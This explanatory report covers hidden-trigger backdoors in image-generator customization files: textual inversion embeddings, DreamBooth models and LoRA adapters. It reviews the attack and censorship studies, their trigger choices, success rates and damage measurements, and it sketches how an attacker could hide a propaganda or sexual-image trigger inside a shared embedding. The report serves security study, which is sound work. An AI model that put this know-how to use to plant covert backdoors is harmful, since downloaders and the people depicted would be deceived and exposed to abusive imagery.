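# Hidden triggers in textual inversion embeddings, DreamBooth models and LoRA adapters for image generators

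## How image generators are customized, and what a hidden trigger is

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion is a widely used generator whose weights anyone can download, and users have trained it to depict many things its makers didn't include, such as a family dog, a comic artist's drawing style or a video-game character. They mostly use three methods. Textual inversion learns a new word, DreamBooth retrains the network that forms the picture, and LoRA stores a change to that network in a small file. People share the resulting files on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, and a person who downloads one usually can't see how its maker trained it.

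The same methods can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a model or adapter that stays inactive until a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, is met. The trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt, though in one published attack it is the presence of a second adapter. The backdoor target is the image content that the attacker wants to appear. In a mild example from *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023), the altered model produced ordinary pictures unless the prompt contained the words "beautiful car", in which case it produced a Chow Chow, a breed of dog.

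### From a prompt to a picture

A component called the tokenizer splits a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog on a road", into words or pieces of words and replaces each with its index in a fixed dictionary. Each index corresponds to one row of a table. The row is a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in Stable Diffusion v1.5). At this stage, "dog" has the same vector in every sentence.

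The text encoder then processes all the vectors together. Stable Diffusion v1.5 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder outputs one vector per token, but each vector now also depends on the words before it. The vector for "car" in "beautiful car" therefore differs from the vector for "car" alone. This is one reason a phrase made of ordinary words can serve as a trigger while each word keeps its usual meaning elsewhere.

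The picture begins as random noise, which a network called the denoiser removes in steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) made this take much less computation by working on a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, instead of on pixels. An autoencoder compresses images into latents. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and its latent has 16,384. The denoiser, which is a U-Net in older models and a transformer in newer ones, takes the noisy latent, the current step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise. The software removes part of the predicted noise and runs the denoiser again, often for several dozen steps. The decoder half of the autoencoder then expands the finished latent into pixels.

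The text steers the denoiser through layers of cross-attention. Each such layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where the queries Q come from the latent, the keys K and values V come from the text vectors, and d is the length of a query. Three matrices of weights produce Q, K and V. For every position in the latent, the layer compares the query with the key of each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the correspondingly weighted mix of values. A region where an animal is taking shape can thus get most of its guidance from "dog" and little from "road". Anyone who wants a word to produce something new can change the vector that the word supplies, or change the weights that turn vectors into a picture.

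Both kinds of change use the loss that trained the generator in the first place:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

During training, the software encodes a picture into a latent z, picks a random step t and adds the amount of random noise ε set for that step, which gives zₜ. The denoiser receives zₜ, t and the encoded caption c, and predicts the noise as ε̂. The loss is the squared difference between ε and ε̂, averaged (E) over pictures, captions, steps and noise samples. It doesn't measure whether the caption correctly describes the picture. If the training set pairs photographs of a backpack with the caption "a dog", lowering the loss trains the model to generate backpacks when the prompt mentions a dog.

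### Textual inversion

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, looked for a way to put an object into a prompt when no existing word describes it well enough. The user supplies three to five pictures and a placeholder, written S*, which gets its own row in the table of word vectors. The row starts as a copy of the vector for a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". Training then pairs the pictures with neutral captions of the form "A photo of S*" and searches for the vector v* that gives the lowest loss:

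v* = argmin over v of E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here c depends on v, because every caption contains S*. Training changes only v, and the rest of the text encoder and the whole denoiser stay fixed. Huang and colleagues describe the method as training the text encoder, which is right only in that the table of vectors belongs to the encoder.

Textual inversion usually produces one vector of 768 numbers, according to *How TI works*, a section of a Packt programming book. At 32 bits per number, the vector takes up 3,072 bytes, or about 3 KB, which is consistent with the "few KBs" stated in Hugging Face's *Textual Inversion* documentation.

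A file of that size can only direct the unchanged denoiser toward something it can already produce. The software looks up the vector only when a prompt contains the placeholder, so the file has no effect on other prompts. This is convenient for honest users, but it also means that a backdoor of this kind leaves ordinary prompts unaffected by construction. Huang and colleagues make this argument before they report any measurements.

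### DreamBooth

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the existing vocabulary and changes the model's weights instead. It also starts from three to five pictures, and gives them all the same caption, such as "a [V] dog". The class noun "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, and the identifier [V] comes to stand for this particular dog.

An English word like "special" makes a poor identifier because training must first undo its existing meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" has a different problem: the tokenizer may split it into single letters, which have strong associations of their own. Ruiz and colleagues therefore searched the tokenizer's dictionary for rare tokens. Hugging Face's *DreamBooth* guide uses "sks" as its example.

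Training then continues with the ordinary loss on all layers of the model, which brings two side effects. The model can gradually lose the ability to draw other members of the class, so that "a dog" starts to yield the user's dog, a problem that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. Its pictures can also become less varied, repeating the poses and viewpoints of the few originals. Their remedy is a prior-preservation loss. Before training starts, the untouched model generates a stock of pictures for the plain prompt "a dog", about a thousand in their runs, and training uses these alongside the user's photographs:

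L = L(user's pictures, "a [V] dog") + λ · L(generated pictures, "a dog")

The number λ sets the weight of the second term, which pulls the model back towards the dogs it generated before fine-tuning. Ruiz and colleagues wrote the loss for Imagen, a Google generator, using the predicted image instead of the predicted noise. *The Big Data Myth* (2023), a paper on generating training data with latent diffusion models, notes that developers later adapted it to those models. In Hugging Face's training script, the second term is optional, and so is training the text encoder along with the denoiser.

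DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights, produces a better likeness than textual inversion, which leaves them frozen. In a user study by Ruiz and colleagues that used Stable Diffusion for both methods, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth for fidelity to the subject and 22% favoured textual inversion. For fidelity to the prompt, 81% favoured DreamBooth and 12% favoured textual inversion. Ruiz and colleagues invented DreamBooth, but the direction of their results is plausible because textual inversion cannot go beyond what the frozen model can draw.

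Full DreamBooth training produces a large checkpoint, a file with the complete weights of a model. The Stable Diffusion v1.5 denoiser has 859,520,964 parameters, according to Ferrotorch, a software project that hosts a converted copy. At 32 bits each, they take up about 3.4 GB, which is roughly the size of a full DreamBooth checkpoint. Because the model uses the altered weights for every prompt, training on one subject can also change pictures that have nothing to do with it. Prior preservation acts directly only on the class that the user names.

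### LoRA

A full copy of a network is an awkward thing to store for every new character or style. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, faced the same difficulty with language models, where one fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 took 350 GB. They left each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and trained only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. With r = 4 and only some of the attention matrices adapted, the GPT-3 file shrank to about 35 MB.

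For example, in the highest-resolution blocks of Stable Diffusion v1.5's U-Net, the cross-attention key matrix turns a text vector of 768 numbers into 320 numbers, so it has 768 × 320 = 245,760 weights. A rank-4 LoRA update needs 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights for A and 4 × 320 = 1,280 for B, a total of 4,352, or under 2% of the original. A reduces the 768 numbers to four and B maps those four to the 320 outputs, so the update can respond to the text along only four directions, though an adapter contains many such updates in different layers.

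According to Hugging Face, the developer cloneofsimo was the first to try LoRA on Stable Diffusion. The standard script in Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide adds the small matrices to the query, key, value and output projections of the denoiser's attention layers. Hugging Face also supports LoRA weights in the text encoder, so one adapter can change both how the generator encodes a prompt and how it draws the image. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an attack study, reports about 11 million parameters in an ordinary LoRA for Stable Diffusion v1.5, compared with 860 million in the denoiser. File size varies with rank and the number of layers covered, and Hugging Face's guides give figures from about 100 MB to a few hundred MB.

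Because the update is added to the weights of the base model (the general generator being customized), users can either keep the adapter separate and load it with the base model, or compute W₀ + BA once and save the result. They can also combine several adapters, either by co-loading them, which applies them together when the software makes an image, or by merging them permanently into one file or checkpoint.

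The same file can be both a DreamBooth model and a LoRA adapter. DreamBooth is a way of pairing pictures with words and training on the pairs, while LoRA is a way of parameterizing and storing the change to the model. Hugging Face, for example, offers a script that does DreamBooth training with LoRA weights. An attack on "DreamBooth" in one paper and an attack on "LoRA" in another may therefore differ less than the labels suggest, or may differ in something else, such as whether the text encoder also changed.

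### Activation words and triggers

Huang and colleagues show that a malicious file can differ from a legitimate one only in the photographs used to train it. Training a model on photographs of one particular Chow Chow with the caption "[V] dog" personalizes it as the method's inventors intended. If the same caption is paired with photographs of a pink backpack, the model learns to produce that backpack when a prompt contains "[V] dog". The procedure, the loss and the amount of work are the same in both cases.

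Every customization file ties a word to new content. An adapter's activation word is the word its maker advertises for calling up what the adapter was built to draw. If a download page tells users to write "sks dog" to get a certain dog, "sks dog" is an activation phrase, however odd it looks. With a backdoor trigger, the maker does not disclose the link between the word and the content, and the content does not fit the word.

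A trigger counts as hidden only if it is undisclosed and produces something the user would not expect. If an adapter's author states on its page that "banana" will produce a cat, nobody who downloads it is deceived. If the author of a character adapter forgets to list the word for a winter costume, the tie is undisclosed, but "winter" still produces roughly what a user would expect. Because of language drift, a carelessly trained DreamBooth model may produce its owner's dog for every mention of "dog", with no warning on the page. A user would have reason to complain, but this is an accident rather than a hidden trigger, since no one chose the condition in order to produce the content.

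Lyu and colleagues combine an activation word and a trigger in one file. In their example, the adapter's advertised function is to draw a certain car when the prompt contains "car", but it draws a cat when the prompt contains "cool car". Their attack depends on the difference between the activation word, "car", and the trigger, "cool car", but they blur it by calling "car" the "benign trigger word".

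Someone inspecting a file's weights may find that a word strongly affects the picture, but the weights don't record whether the maker told the public about it. A strong link between a word and an image is not enough to identify a hidden trigger, because a good character adapter should have one too.

### The attacker, the user and the file

The published attacks mostly assume that the attacker trains a file and uploads it to a sharing site under an ordinary description, and that a user downloads it, loads it into a generator and writes their own prompts. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, the attacker fully controls training and can publish on any open platform, but cannot access the user's prompts and does not know what they are. The attacker has no control over the user's machine either. The harm comes through the pictures, and the attack does not need malicious code to run when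 the file loads.

An attacker needs few resources. Lyu and colleagues describe one who downloads a public base model and prepares a small set of pictures, most of which teach the adapter its advertised function while the rest teach it the backdoor. The advertised function has to work well because it is what makes people want the file. A popular LoRA on Civitai can draw hundreds of thousands of downloads or more, they write. They list advertising, political propaganda and extremist content among the possible targets. Huang and colleagues add sexual imagery and stress that a few photographs are enough to target a specific person. This matters because a picture of a known president in place of a car could cause much more trouble than a picture of an unspecified man.

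The choice of trigger matters because the attacker cannot write the prompt. Users will almost never type a rare string by accident, which keeps the backdoor hidden but also means that few people will activate it. An everyday phrase will reach more people and is harder to notice in a prompt, but it is closer to words that must keep working normally. Huang and colleagues prefer phrases like "beautiful car" because they are inconspicuous. Lyu and colleagues put a common adjective in front of the activation word, which users of the adapter are likely to write anyway.

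The two studies differ in how the file reaches the user. Huang and colleagues describe publishing a poisoned model. Lyu and colleagues object that earlier attacks of this sort require the user to download a compromised base model, and that a separate LoRA file is much easier to spread. This objection holds for DreamBooth in its original form, but it is less convincing for textual inversion, where the embedding file is only a few kilobytes and also loads on top of a clean model.

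### How researchers measure an attack

Papers on these attacks mainly report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of images made from triggered prompts that a classifier identifies as showing the backdoor target. Huang and colleagues generated 100 images per triggered prompt and used CLIP to decide whether each was closer to the class named in the trigger, say a car, or to the class of the target, say a dog. Any dog therefore counts as a success, even one that looks nothing like the dog in the attacker's photographs. Lyu and colleagues instead used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, to classify the images, so the two sets of percentages are not fully comparable. ASR is measured only on prompts that contain the trigger, so it doesn't measure how often real users would type the trigger phrase.

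Two further measures concern the damage to normal use. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses an image-recognition network to reduce each image to a list of features, then compares the statistics of those features between two sets of images. A lower value means the sets are more similar, but FID never reaches zero in practice. When Huang and colleagues compared two batches from the same clean model, differing only in the random starting noise, they got values from about 6 for clocks to about 18 for cars. An FID of 17 from a suspect model would therefore be unremarkable for cars but would point to a real change for clocks.

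The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. A higher score means a closer match. Lyu and colleagues report 33.12 for unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 32.36 with a harmless LoRA. Since harmless customization lowered the score by less than one point in their set-up, a backdoored adapter with a similar drop would not stand out by this measure.

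## Attack experiments with textual inversion and DreamBooth

Huang and colleagues introduced the idea of using customization itself as the attack. They put their study online in May 2023 and published it in early 2024 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Earlier attackers of image generators had retrained the denoiser or the text encoder. BadT2I, which Huang and colleagues treat as the best earlier attack, needed hundreds of pairs of pictures and captions, and its trigger could only produce a general category, such as a dog, but not a particular dog. Huang and colleagues instead ran ordinary textual inversion and DreamBooth, changing only the training photographs by pairing the caption with four to six pictures of the wrong object.

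Huang and colleagues say on their project page that they followed two public Hugging Face notebooks and supplied mismatched pictures and captions, so they didn't need to write any attack software. The photographs came from the dataset released by DreamBooth's inventors. Every run used a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card with 32 GB of memory, for 2,000 training steps with textual inversion and 300 with DreamBooth. Huang and colleagues put the time at "minutes" in one passage and at tens of minutes in another, whereas training a generator from scratch can take hundreds of GPU days. In either case, anyone who can rent a graphics card for an afternoon could run the attack.

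### New tokens and existing tokens

Huang and colleagues divide the attacks into nouveau-token and legacy-token attacks. In a nouveau-token attack, which uses textual inversion, the trigger gets its own row in the table of word vectors. If the caption is "[V] dog" and the pictures show a backpack, training finds a vector that makes the unchanged denoiser generate the backpack.

Prompts without the trigger never use that row, so they produce the same images as before the attack. Huang and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that the model will never generate the target without the trigger, because it will still draw a backpack if a prompt asks for one, as it did before the attack.

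If the attacker registers "beautiful car" as a single dictionary entry, the tokenizer treats the two words as one new word, with a vector independent of those for "beautiful" and "car". A trigger made of everyday words therefore belongs to the new-token family if the whole phrase has its own row in the embedding table.

DreamBooth adds no row to the embedding table. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the tokenizer splits "[V]" into three characters already in its vocabulary, "[", "V" and "]", and the text encoder stays fixed. Training changes only how the denoiser responds to the resulting text vectors. For an honest user this is a small adjustment, since "[V] dog" already produces dogs. In an existing-token attack, the training pictures might show a car instead. The denoiser has already learned from a huge number of pictures to link the text vectors for "[V] dog" with dogs, and the new training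 pushes it to link the same vectors with a car. Huang and colleagues argue that it ends up between the two, sometimes drawing a dog and sometimes the car. For a fixed prompt, only the random starting noise differs between images, so the noise would determine which one appears.

This account is reasonable, but Huang and colleagues support it only with success rates, and a lower rate could have other causes, such as too little training. Given their batch sizes, the textual inversion runs processed about 8,000 pictures, counting repeats, and the DreamBooth runs about 600. Even with equal numbers of pictures, the comparison wouldn't have been fair, because the two methods change different parameters at different speeds.

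### How often the target appeared

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues paired each of two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", with each of five target objects: a backpack, a can, a clock, a bowl and a dog. For each of the ten pairs, they trained one model with textual inversion and one with DreamBooth. They measured each model's ASR on a single prompt, "A photo of a [V] car" or "A photo of a [V] fridge".

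Textual inversion reached an ASR of 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair. DreamBooth ranged from 0.44, for a bowl in place of "[V] car", to 1.00, with an average of 0.87. Its results differed greatly between the two triggers. With "[V] fridge", DreamBooth produced the backpack in 89% of images and each of the other four targets in at least 98%. With "[V] car", it averaged 76%. Perhaps the model represents cars more strongly than fridges, which would make the original meaning harder to replace. The unmodified model's images weakly support this, as CLIP recognized all of its cars and 94% of its fridges.

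The preprint of the study, *Zero-Day Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Personalization* (Huang, Guo and Juefei-Xu, 2023), extends the test to 15 targets, including a cat, a candle, a boot and a teapot. Textual inversion had an average success rate of 99.3% over the 30 pairs, and the DreamBooth figures average about 92%. Even with "[V] car", DreamBooth reached 98% or more for seven of the 15 targets. An attack that uses existing tokens can therefore succeed nearly every time, and its success is a matter of chance for only some of the pairs.

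Huang and colleagues compare their 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I. They don't describe running BadT2I with the same triggers and targets, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. They also claim the advantage of reproducing one particular object instead of a category. The evidence for this is sample pictures, since the ASR counts any dog as a success. In one sample, the trigger "young people" produced the face of Donald Trump.

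A second experiment always used six training pictures but varied how many showed the target, a dog. The other pictures, which the clean model had generated, showed cars or fridges and had the same caption.

| Dog pictures among the six | Textual inversion, "[V] car" | Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
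| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

One or two dog pictures had almost no effect with either method. With three, textual inversion produced dogs in half to three quarters of the images, while DreamBooth with "[V] car" produced few dogs until all six pictures showed dogs. Each cell is based on 100 images from one trained model, and the slight drop from 0.75 to 0.73 indicates roughly how noisy the results are.

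Huang and colleagues describe the attack as few-shot and write that a single picture can be enough. The experiment tests whether an attacker can hide a few target pictures among ordinary ones with the same caption, which failed with one or two target pictures out of six. It doesn't test the single-picture claim, because the single dog picture was mixed with five pictures of something else.

### Damage to ordinary prompts

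Even an attack with a high success rate is of little use if the model fails on everything else, because users will delete it. Huang and colleagues therefore prompted each of the ten models per method for "a photo of" seven ordinary things, generated 100 images of each and classified them with CLIP.

For textual inversion, CLIP correctly classified an average of at least 99% of the images in every category, and FID was about the same as between two batches from the clean model. These results were almost certain because none of the prompts contained the new token.

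The DreamBooth models were badly damaged:

| Prompt | Correct, clean model | Correct, DreamBooth attack | FID, clean model | FID, DreamBooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backpack | 0.98 | 0.09 | 10.6 | 82.3 |
| bowl | 1.00 | 0.21 | 7.2 | 77.2 |
| can | 0.96 | 0.42 | 16.2 | 79.7 |
| clock | 1.00 | 0.41 | 6.0 | 66.5 |
| dog | 1.00 | 0.43 | 8.9 | 74.8 |
| car | 1.00 | 0.21 | 18.0 | 85.0 |
| fridge | 0.94 | 0.06 | 6.7 | 95.0 |

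These averages are from the preprint by Huang and colleagues. The attack looks more successful in the conference version because the averages there also include each model's score on its own target. A model trained to produce backpacks gets credit for drawing a backpack on request, which raises the backpack average from 0.09 to 0.27.

The damage also makes the success rates harder to interpret. The five DreamBooth models with the trigger "[V] fridge" had ASRs between 0.89 and 1.00. When the prompt contained plain "fridge", without "[V]", CLIP recognized a fridge in at most 2% of their images. Huang and colleagues don't report what the other images showed. If they showed the target, the "trigger" made little difference, and the models had learned to draw one object for many different requests. Showing that these models contain a backdoor would require knowing how often the target appears without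 the trigger.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. One model was meant to replace "[V] car" with a bowl, but CLIP placed 56 of 100 triggered images closer to a car than to a bowl. For plain "car", the same model produced recognizable cars only 1% of the time. Many of the triggered images probably resembled neither object, and CLIP had to choose between the two. That is more likely than the trigger bringing the cars back. The preprint also shows sample pictures from a DreamBooth attack that pairs "[V] car" with a dog, and Huang and colleagues conclude from them that the ordinary meaning of "car" survived. In the table of measurements, however, the model with that trigger and target produced recognizable cars for 15% of plain "car" prompts. The sample prompts placed the car "on a road", which may have helped, but Huang and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

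#### Was prior preservation switched on?

Part of the damage may be language drift, which DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss is meant to prevent. Huang and colleagues don't state whether they used this loss. They write that they followed Hugging Face's defaults, and their project page names the notebook, Hugging Face's *Dreambooth fine-tuning for Stable Diffusion using d🧨ffusers*.

The defaults in related material suggest that prior preservation loss was off. The basic DreamBooth command in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* runs without it, and users have to set a flag to turn it on. The flag defaults to "False" in *train dreambooth*, an example script for DreamBooth training with adapters, and in the notebook code reproduced in Paperspace's *Stable Diffusion Tutorial Part 1*. A default run without prior preservation is the most likely reading of Huang and colleagues' description,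 though these defaults don't prove which setting they used.

If so, they tested the existing-token attack in a setup that DreamBooth's inventors would have expected to cause drift. For the trigger "[V] car", prior preservation would have added pictures of ordinary cars captioned "a photo of a car". That could have reduced the damage to cars, and it would also have trained the denoiser to separate "[V] car" from "car", which is what an attacker wants. It is less clear that it would have prevented damage to clocks and backpacks, since the extra loss acts directly on only one class.

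Huang and colleagues also compared the poisoned DreamBooth models only with the original generator, not with a clean DreamBooth model trained for the same 300 steps on pictures that match their captions. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage comes from the mismatch between caption and picture and how much from DreamBooth itself. Their conclusion that existing-token attacks are unsuitable is sound for the models they trained, but too strong for DreamBooth in general. The LoRA attackers in the next section also change weights, and they mix in ordinary pictures to limit this kind of harm.

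### The wording of the trigger

Huang and colleagues also compared ways of phrasing the trigger by looking at sample images for the prompt "a photo of a [N] on a road", with different words in place of [N].

The first textual inversion experiment trained the single token "[V]" to represent a particular can. "[V]" and "[V] can" both produced that can, and "can" alone still produced ordinary cans, but "[V] car" produced cars with a surface like the can's. Because "[V]" and "car" are separate tokens here, the text encoder receives both vectors, and the picture combines them. This is a drawback for an attacker, since an odd texture in unrelated pictures might reveal the trigger.

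They then registered "[V] dog" as a single unit, again with the can as the target. The phrase reliably produced the can in the samples, and "dog" and "can" kept their meanings. "[V] can" no longer produced the target, which makes sense if only the full phrase activates the new vector.

"Beautiful car", registered as a unit for the dog, worked the same way, with "beautiful", "car" and "dog" each behaving normally on their own. In other samples, Huang and colleagues used "beautiful teapot" to generate a vase and "small nice cat" to generate a toy duck.

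The preprint reports ASR figures only for "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", not for any of these everyday phrases. This gap isn't serious for textual inversion, because the trigger's spelling determines when the software looks up the vector, not what the trained vector makes the denoiser draw. It does matter for DreamBooth, where the words in the trigger supply the text vectors. In the preprint's DreamBooth samples, when the trigger was "[V] car", the model linked the dog mostly to the rare string "[V]". When the trigger was "beautiful car", the attack disturbed both "beautiful" and "car". These few samples suggest that the most natural wording was the worst one for DreamBooth.

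An attack that adds a token makes the dictionary longer. Huang and colleagues suggest that a user with access to the model could test new tokens as possible triggers, but they call this difficult because the user doesn't know which of the tens of thousands of entries are new. It seems easier than they suggest for a model built on a public tokenizer, since anyone can compare the dictionary with the original and list the additions. This comparison would not reveal an attack that uses an existing token. Huang and colleagues described that kind of attack as potentially harder to defend against in the preprint's abstract, but omitted this point from the conference abstract.

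### What happens when only the embedding file travels

In every scenario in the preprint, a user starts by downloading a complete image generator. In one, an artist downloads a poisoned model and teaches it to draw her dog. She then asks for "[V] dog standing on the beautiful lawn" without knowing that an attacker has linked "beautiful lawn" to pictures of a naked person. In another, a company that sells shovels builds an advertising campaign on a model in which the word "miner" always produces Black miners, and a critic accuses the company of discrimination.

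In these scenarios, the attacker adds the new token to the model's dictionary before the user receives the model. The attack stays hidden because the user has no reason to know the token exists. Hiding the attack this way requires the attacker to distribute the full model, or at least its tokenizer and text encoder, although the attack itself consists of one vector.

People who share textual inversions normally share only the embedding, which the user then has to choose, load and type by name in a prompt. Suppose an attacker trains an embedding on a dog, then uploads it as "beautiful car" and describes it as a way to get better-looking cars. At the 99% reliability that Huang and colleagues measured, nearly everyone who tries it gets a dog. The deception is obvious at first use because the embedding has no legitimate function that could conceal it.

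Some of the surprise could return if a user's software kept many embeddings loaded and the user forgot that one of them was assigned to a common phrase. Huang and colleagues don't test this case. Their textual inversion result therefore applies to poisoned models with an extended dictionary, and is much weaker evidence about the small embedding files that people exchange. Someone hiding a trigger in an embedding alone would need a vector that produces the promised subject most of the time and something else under a particular condition.

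### A trigger inside the embedding

Researchers have built such vectors for protection. Huang and colleagues had already suggested in the preprint that a company could prove a model was its own with a secret trigger, a special token that produces the company's logo. In *THEMIS*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues use a trigger to restrict what others can do with a published embedding. An earlier version was titled *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*.

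The running example is an embedding of the Eiffel Tower, which someone could use to make a false news picture of the tower on fire. The publisher lists words that shouldn't be combined with the subject, such as "on fire". The activation word is S\*, and a prompt like "a painting of S\*" still produces the tower. A prompt like "a photo of S\* on fire" contains the trigger "on fire" and produces the backdoor target, a red teapot.

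The publisher has no control over the user's computer in this scenario. The user can run an unfiltered copy of Stable Diffusion and type anything, so the restriction has to travel inside the embedding. Wu and colleagues train it with the ordinary textual inversion loss plus a second part:

v\* = argmin over v of { E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² + λ · Σᵢ E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, t, cᵢ)‖² }

The first part pairs photographs of the tower with neutral captions c that contain S\*, which keeps the embedding useful. The second part covers the listed words. For the i-th word, cᵢ is a caption that contains both S\* and that word, and zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the noisy latent of the preset picture. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. As in normal textual inversion, training changes only the vector v.

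The frozen text encoder makes it possible for a fixed vector to produce a teapot only when the prompt mentions fire, even though the vector itself contains no such rule. The encoder combines S\* with the other words in the prompt, so the denoiser receives different text vectors for "a photo of S\*" and "a photo of S\* on fire". Training searches for a value of v that makes the first set lead to the tower and the second to the teapot.

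Computing the second part for every listed word at every step made training with ten words take about 5.5 times as long as for a normal embedding. Wu and colleagues therefore choose at random, for each training example, between a photograph of the subject and a preset picture with one of the listed words. This makes the preset pictures less faithful, but a blurred teapot prevents an image of a burning tower as well as a sharp one does. To handle synonyms, they group words with similar vectors and give each group its own preset picture.

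#### Results

The experiments tested the method on the original latent diffusion model and on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with five photographs of the subject and two of each preset picture. The misuse scenarios were deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content. A hundred people aged 21 to 30 judged whether images matched the forbidden prompts. The protection success rate is the share of images that did not match.

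| Scenario | Latent diffusion, normal embedding | Latent diffusion, THEMIS | Stable Diffusion 2.1, normal embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1, THEMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 3% | 99% | 25% | 98% |
| Sexual material | 8% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 100% | 33% | 95% |
| Shocking content | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

These percentages count an image as protected whenever it fails to show the forbidden scene, whether or not the preset picture appears, so they aren't attack success rates. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a prompt for a naked person yields five teapots, two people in ordinary clothes and one naked body, which they score as seven out of eight. This matters because Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to produce the forbidden sexual image in 47% of cases even with normal embeddings, which have no protection. A separate measurement of CLIP image similarity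 shows that the preset picture did usually appear. Images from forbidden prompts scored 0.49 to 0.56 against the preset picture with normal embeddings and 0.68 to 0.75 with THEMIS.

The hidden triggers had little effect on normal use. The CLIP similarity between generated images and the subject's photographs fell by 0.02 to 0.04 on the latent diffusion model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it rose slightly in one scenario, barely changed in two others and fell from 0.85 to 0.80 for sexual material. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to over-censorship, meaning that the preset picture sometimes interferes with permitted prompts.

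#### Attempts to get around it

The trigger still worked when the wording changed. Wu and colleagues had trained it only on captions with the forbidden word directly before S\*, yet it worked in 99 to 100% of cases when they moved the word to the start or end of the prompt, or shortened "on fire" to "fire". With misspellings such as "fyre" and "neked", protection was 89 to 95%. Synonyms missing from the list also set it off, more reliably the closer their vectors were to the listed word's. In some cases, neither the forbidden scene nor the preset picture appeared. Wu and colleagues suspect that training had made S\* generally worse at combining with words whose vectors are near the listed word's.

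Wu and colleagues could not remove the trigger by changing the file without harming the embedding. When they deleted one vector from embeddings of two or three vectors, protection stayed between 91 and 99%, but the subject became hard to recognize. Adding random noise to the vector lowered protection to about 93% at worst. Further training on the embedding's own harmless images made almost no difference. They explain that the embedding already fits these images well, so the loss is small and training changes little.

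They also simulated an attacker searching for substitute words that avoid the trigger. Two of the three search methods produced the forbidden scene, but without the tower. The third found substitutes so close to the listed words that they also set off the trigger.

Wu and colleagues also tested the embedding with modified generators, which matters for attacks because users of sharing sites often combine an embedding with a fine-tuned model. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on sexual images with a LoRA, the embedding still protected in 96% of cases, compared with 1% for a normal embedding. On Openjourney, a popular fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion v1.5, the figures were 98% and 3%. According to Wu and colleagues, the trigger still worked because such fine-tuning leaves the text encoder largely unchanged.

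#### Limits, and use by an attacker

The method's protection depends on Wu and colleagues' assumption that the user cannot train a new embedding, mostly for lack of pictures. That is plausible for a private person or an unpublished artwork, but for the Eiffel Tower, a user who gets the teapot can collect five photographs and train an unrestricted embedding. The publisher also has to train the restriction in from the start with the original photographs, so a site like Civitai couldn't add it to files that others upload. Wu and colleagues concede that the list of words will never be complete.

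The embedding also has limited space. For the latent diffusion model, each vector has 1,280 numbers, or about 5 KB. With three groups of forbidden words, protection was 94 to 100%, but the preset pictures started to merge, and the model drew an alarm clock and an elephant statue in the shape of a red teapot. With more groups, pictures of the subject itself got worse. Adding vectors eased the problem.

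The same training objective could also be used maliciously. A publisher could offer an embedding for an attractive style, choose a common word as the trigger and set an advertisement or a political image as the target. Unlike the embedding named "beautiful car", this one would produce the style described on its page until the user happened to add the trigger word.

Wu and colleagues didn't test such an attack, and two features of their experiments make it uncertain how well it would work. First, their triggers were mostly drastic words like "naked" and "burning", whose effect spreads to neighbouring words. A common adjective has many more neighbours that must keep working. Second, their targets could be crude, but they point out that an attacker, unlike a censor, needs a faithful picture of the target. The merged teapots suggest that a single vector has little room for a recognizable face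 in addition to its advertised subject.

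## Attack experiments with a single LoRA adapter

A backdoor in a LoRA adapter is easier to deliver than most of the attacks described so far, because the user doesn't have to download a poisoned model. The adapter is often a file of 2 to 200 MB (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Customization under Fire*), and it runs on the user's own clean base model. Checking that the base model is unaltered won't reveal the backdoor, which arrives in a separate file that the user picked for its style or character.

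The attacker gives up some control in return, because people often load an adapter on a fine-tuned version of the base model that the adapter's maker has never seen, and they can change its strength or add other adapters. Chen and colleagues designed PoisonLoRA for these conditions, so this report covers it with the experiments on combined adapters. In the experiments below, the adapter mostly runs alone.

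### Earlier backdoors in adapters

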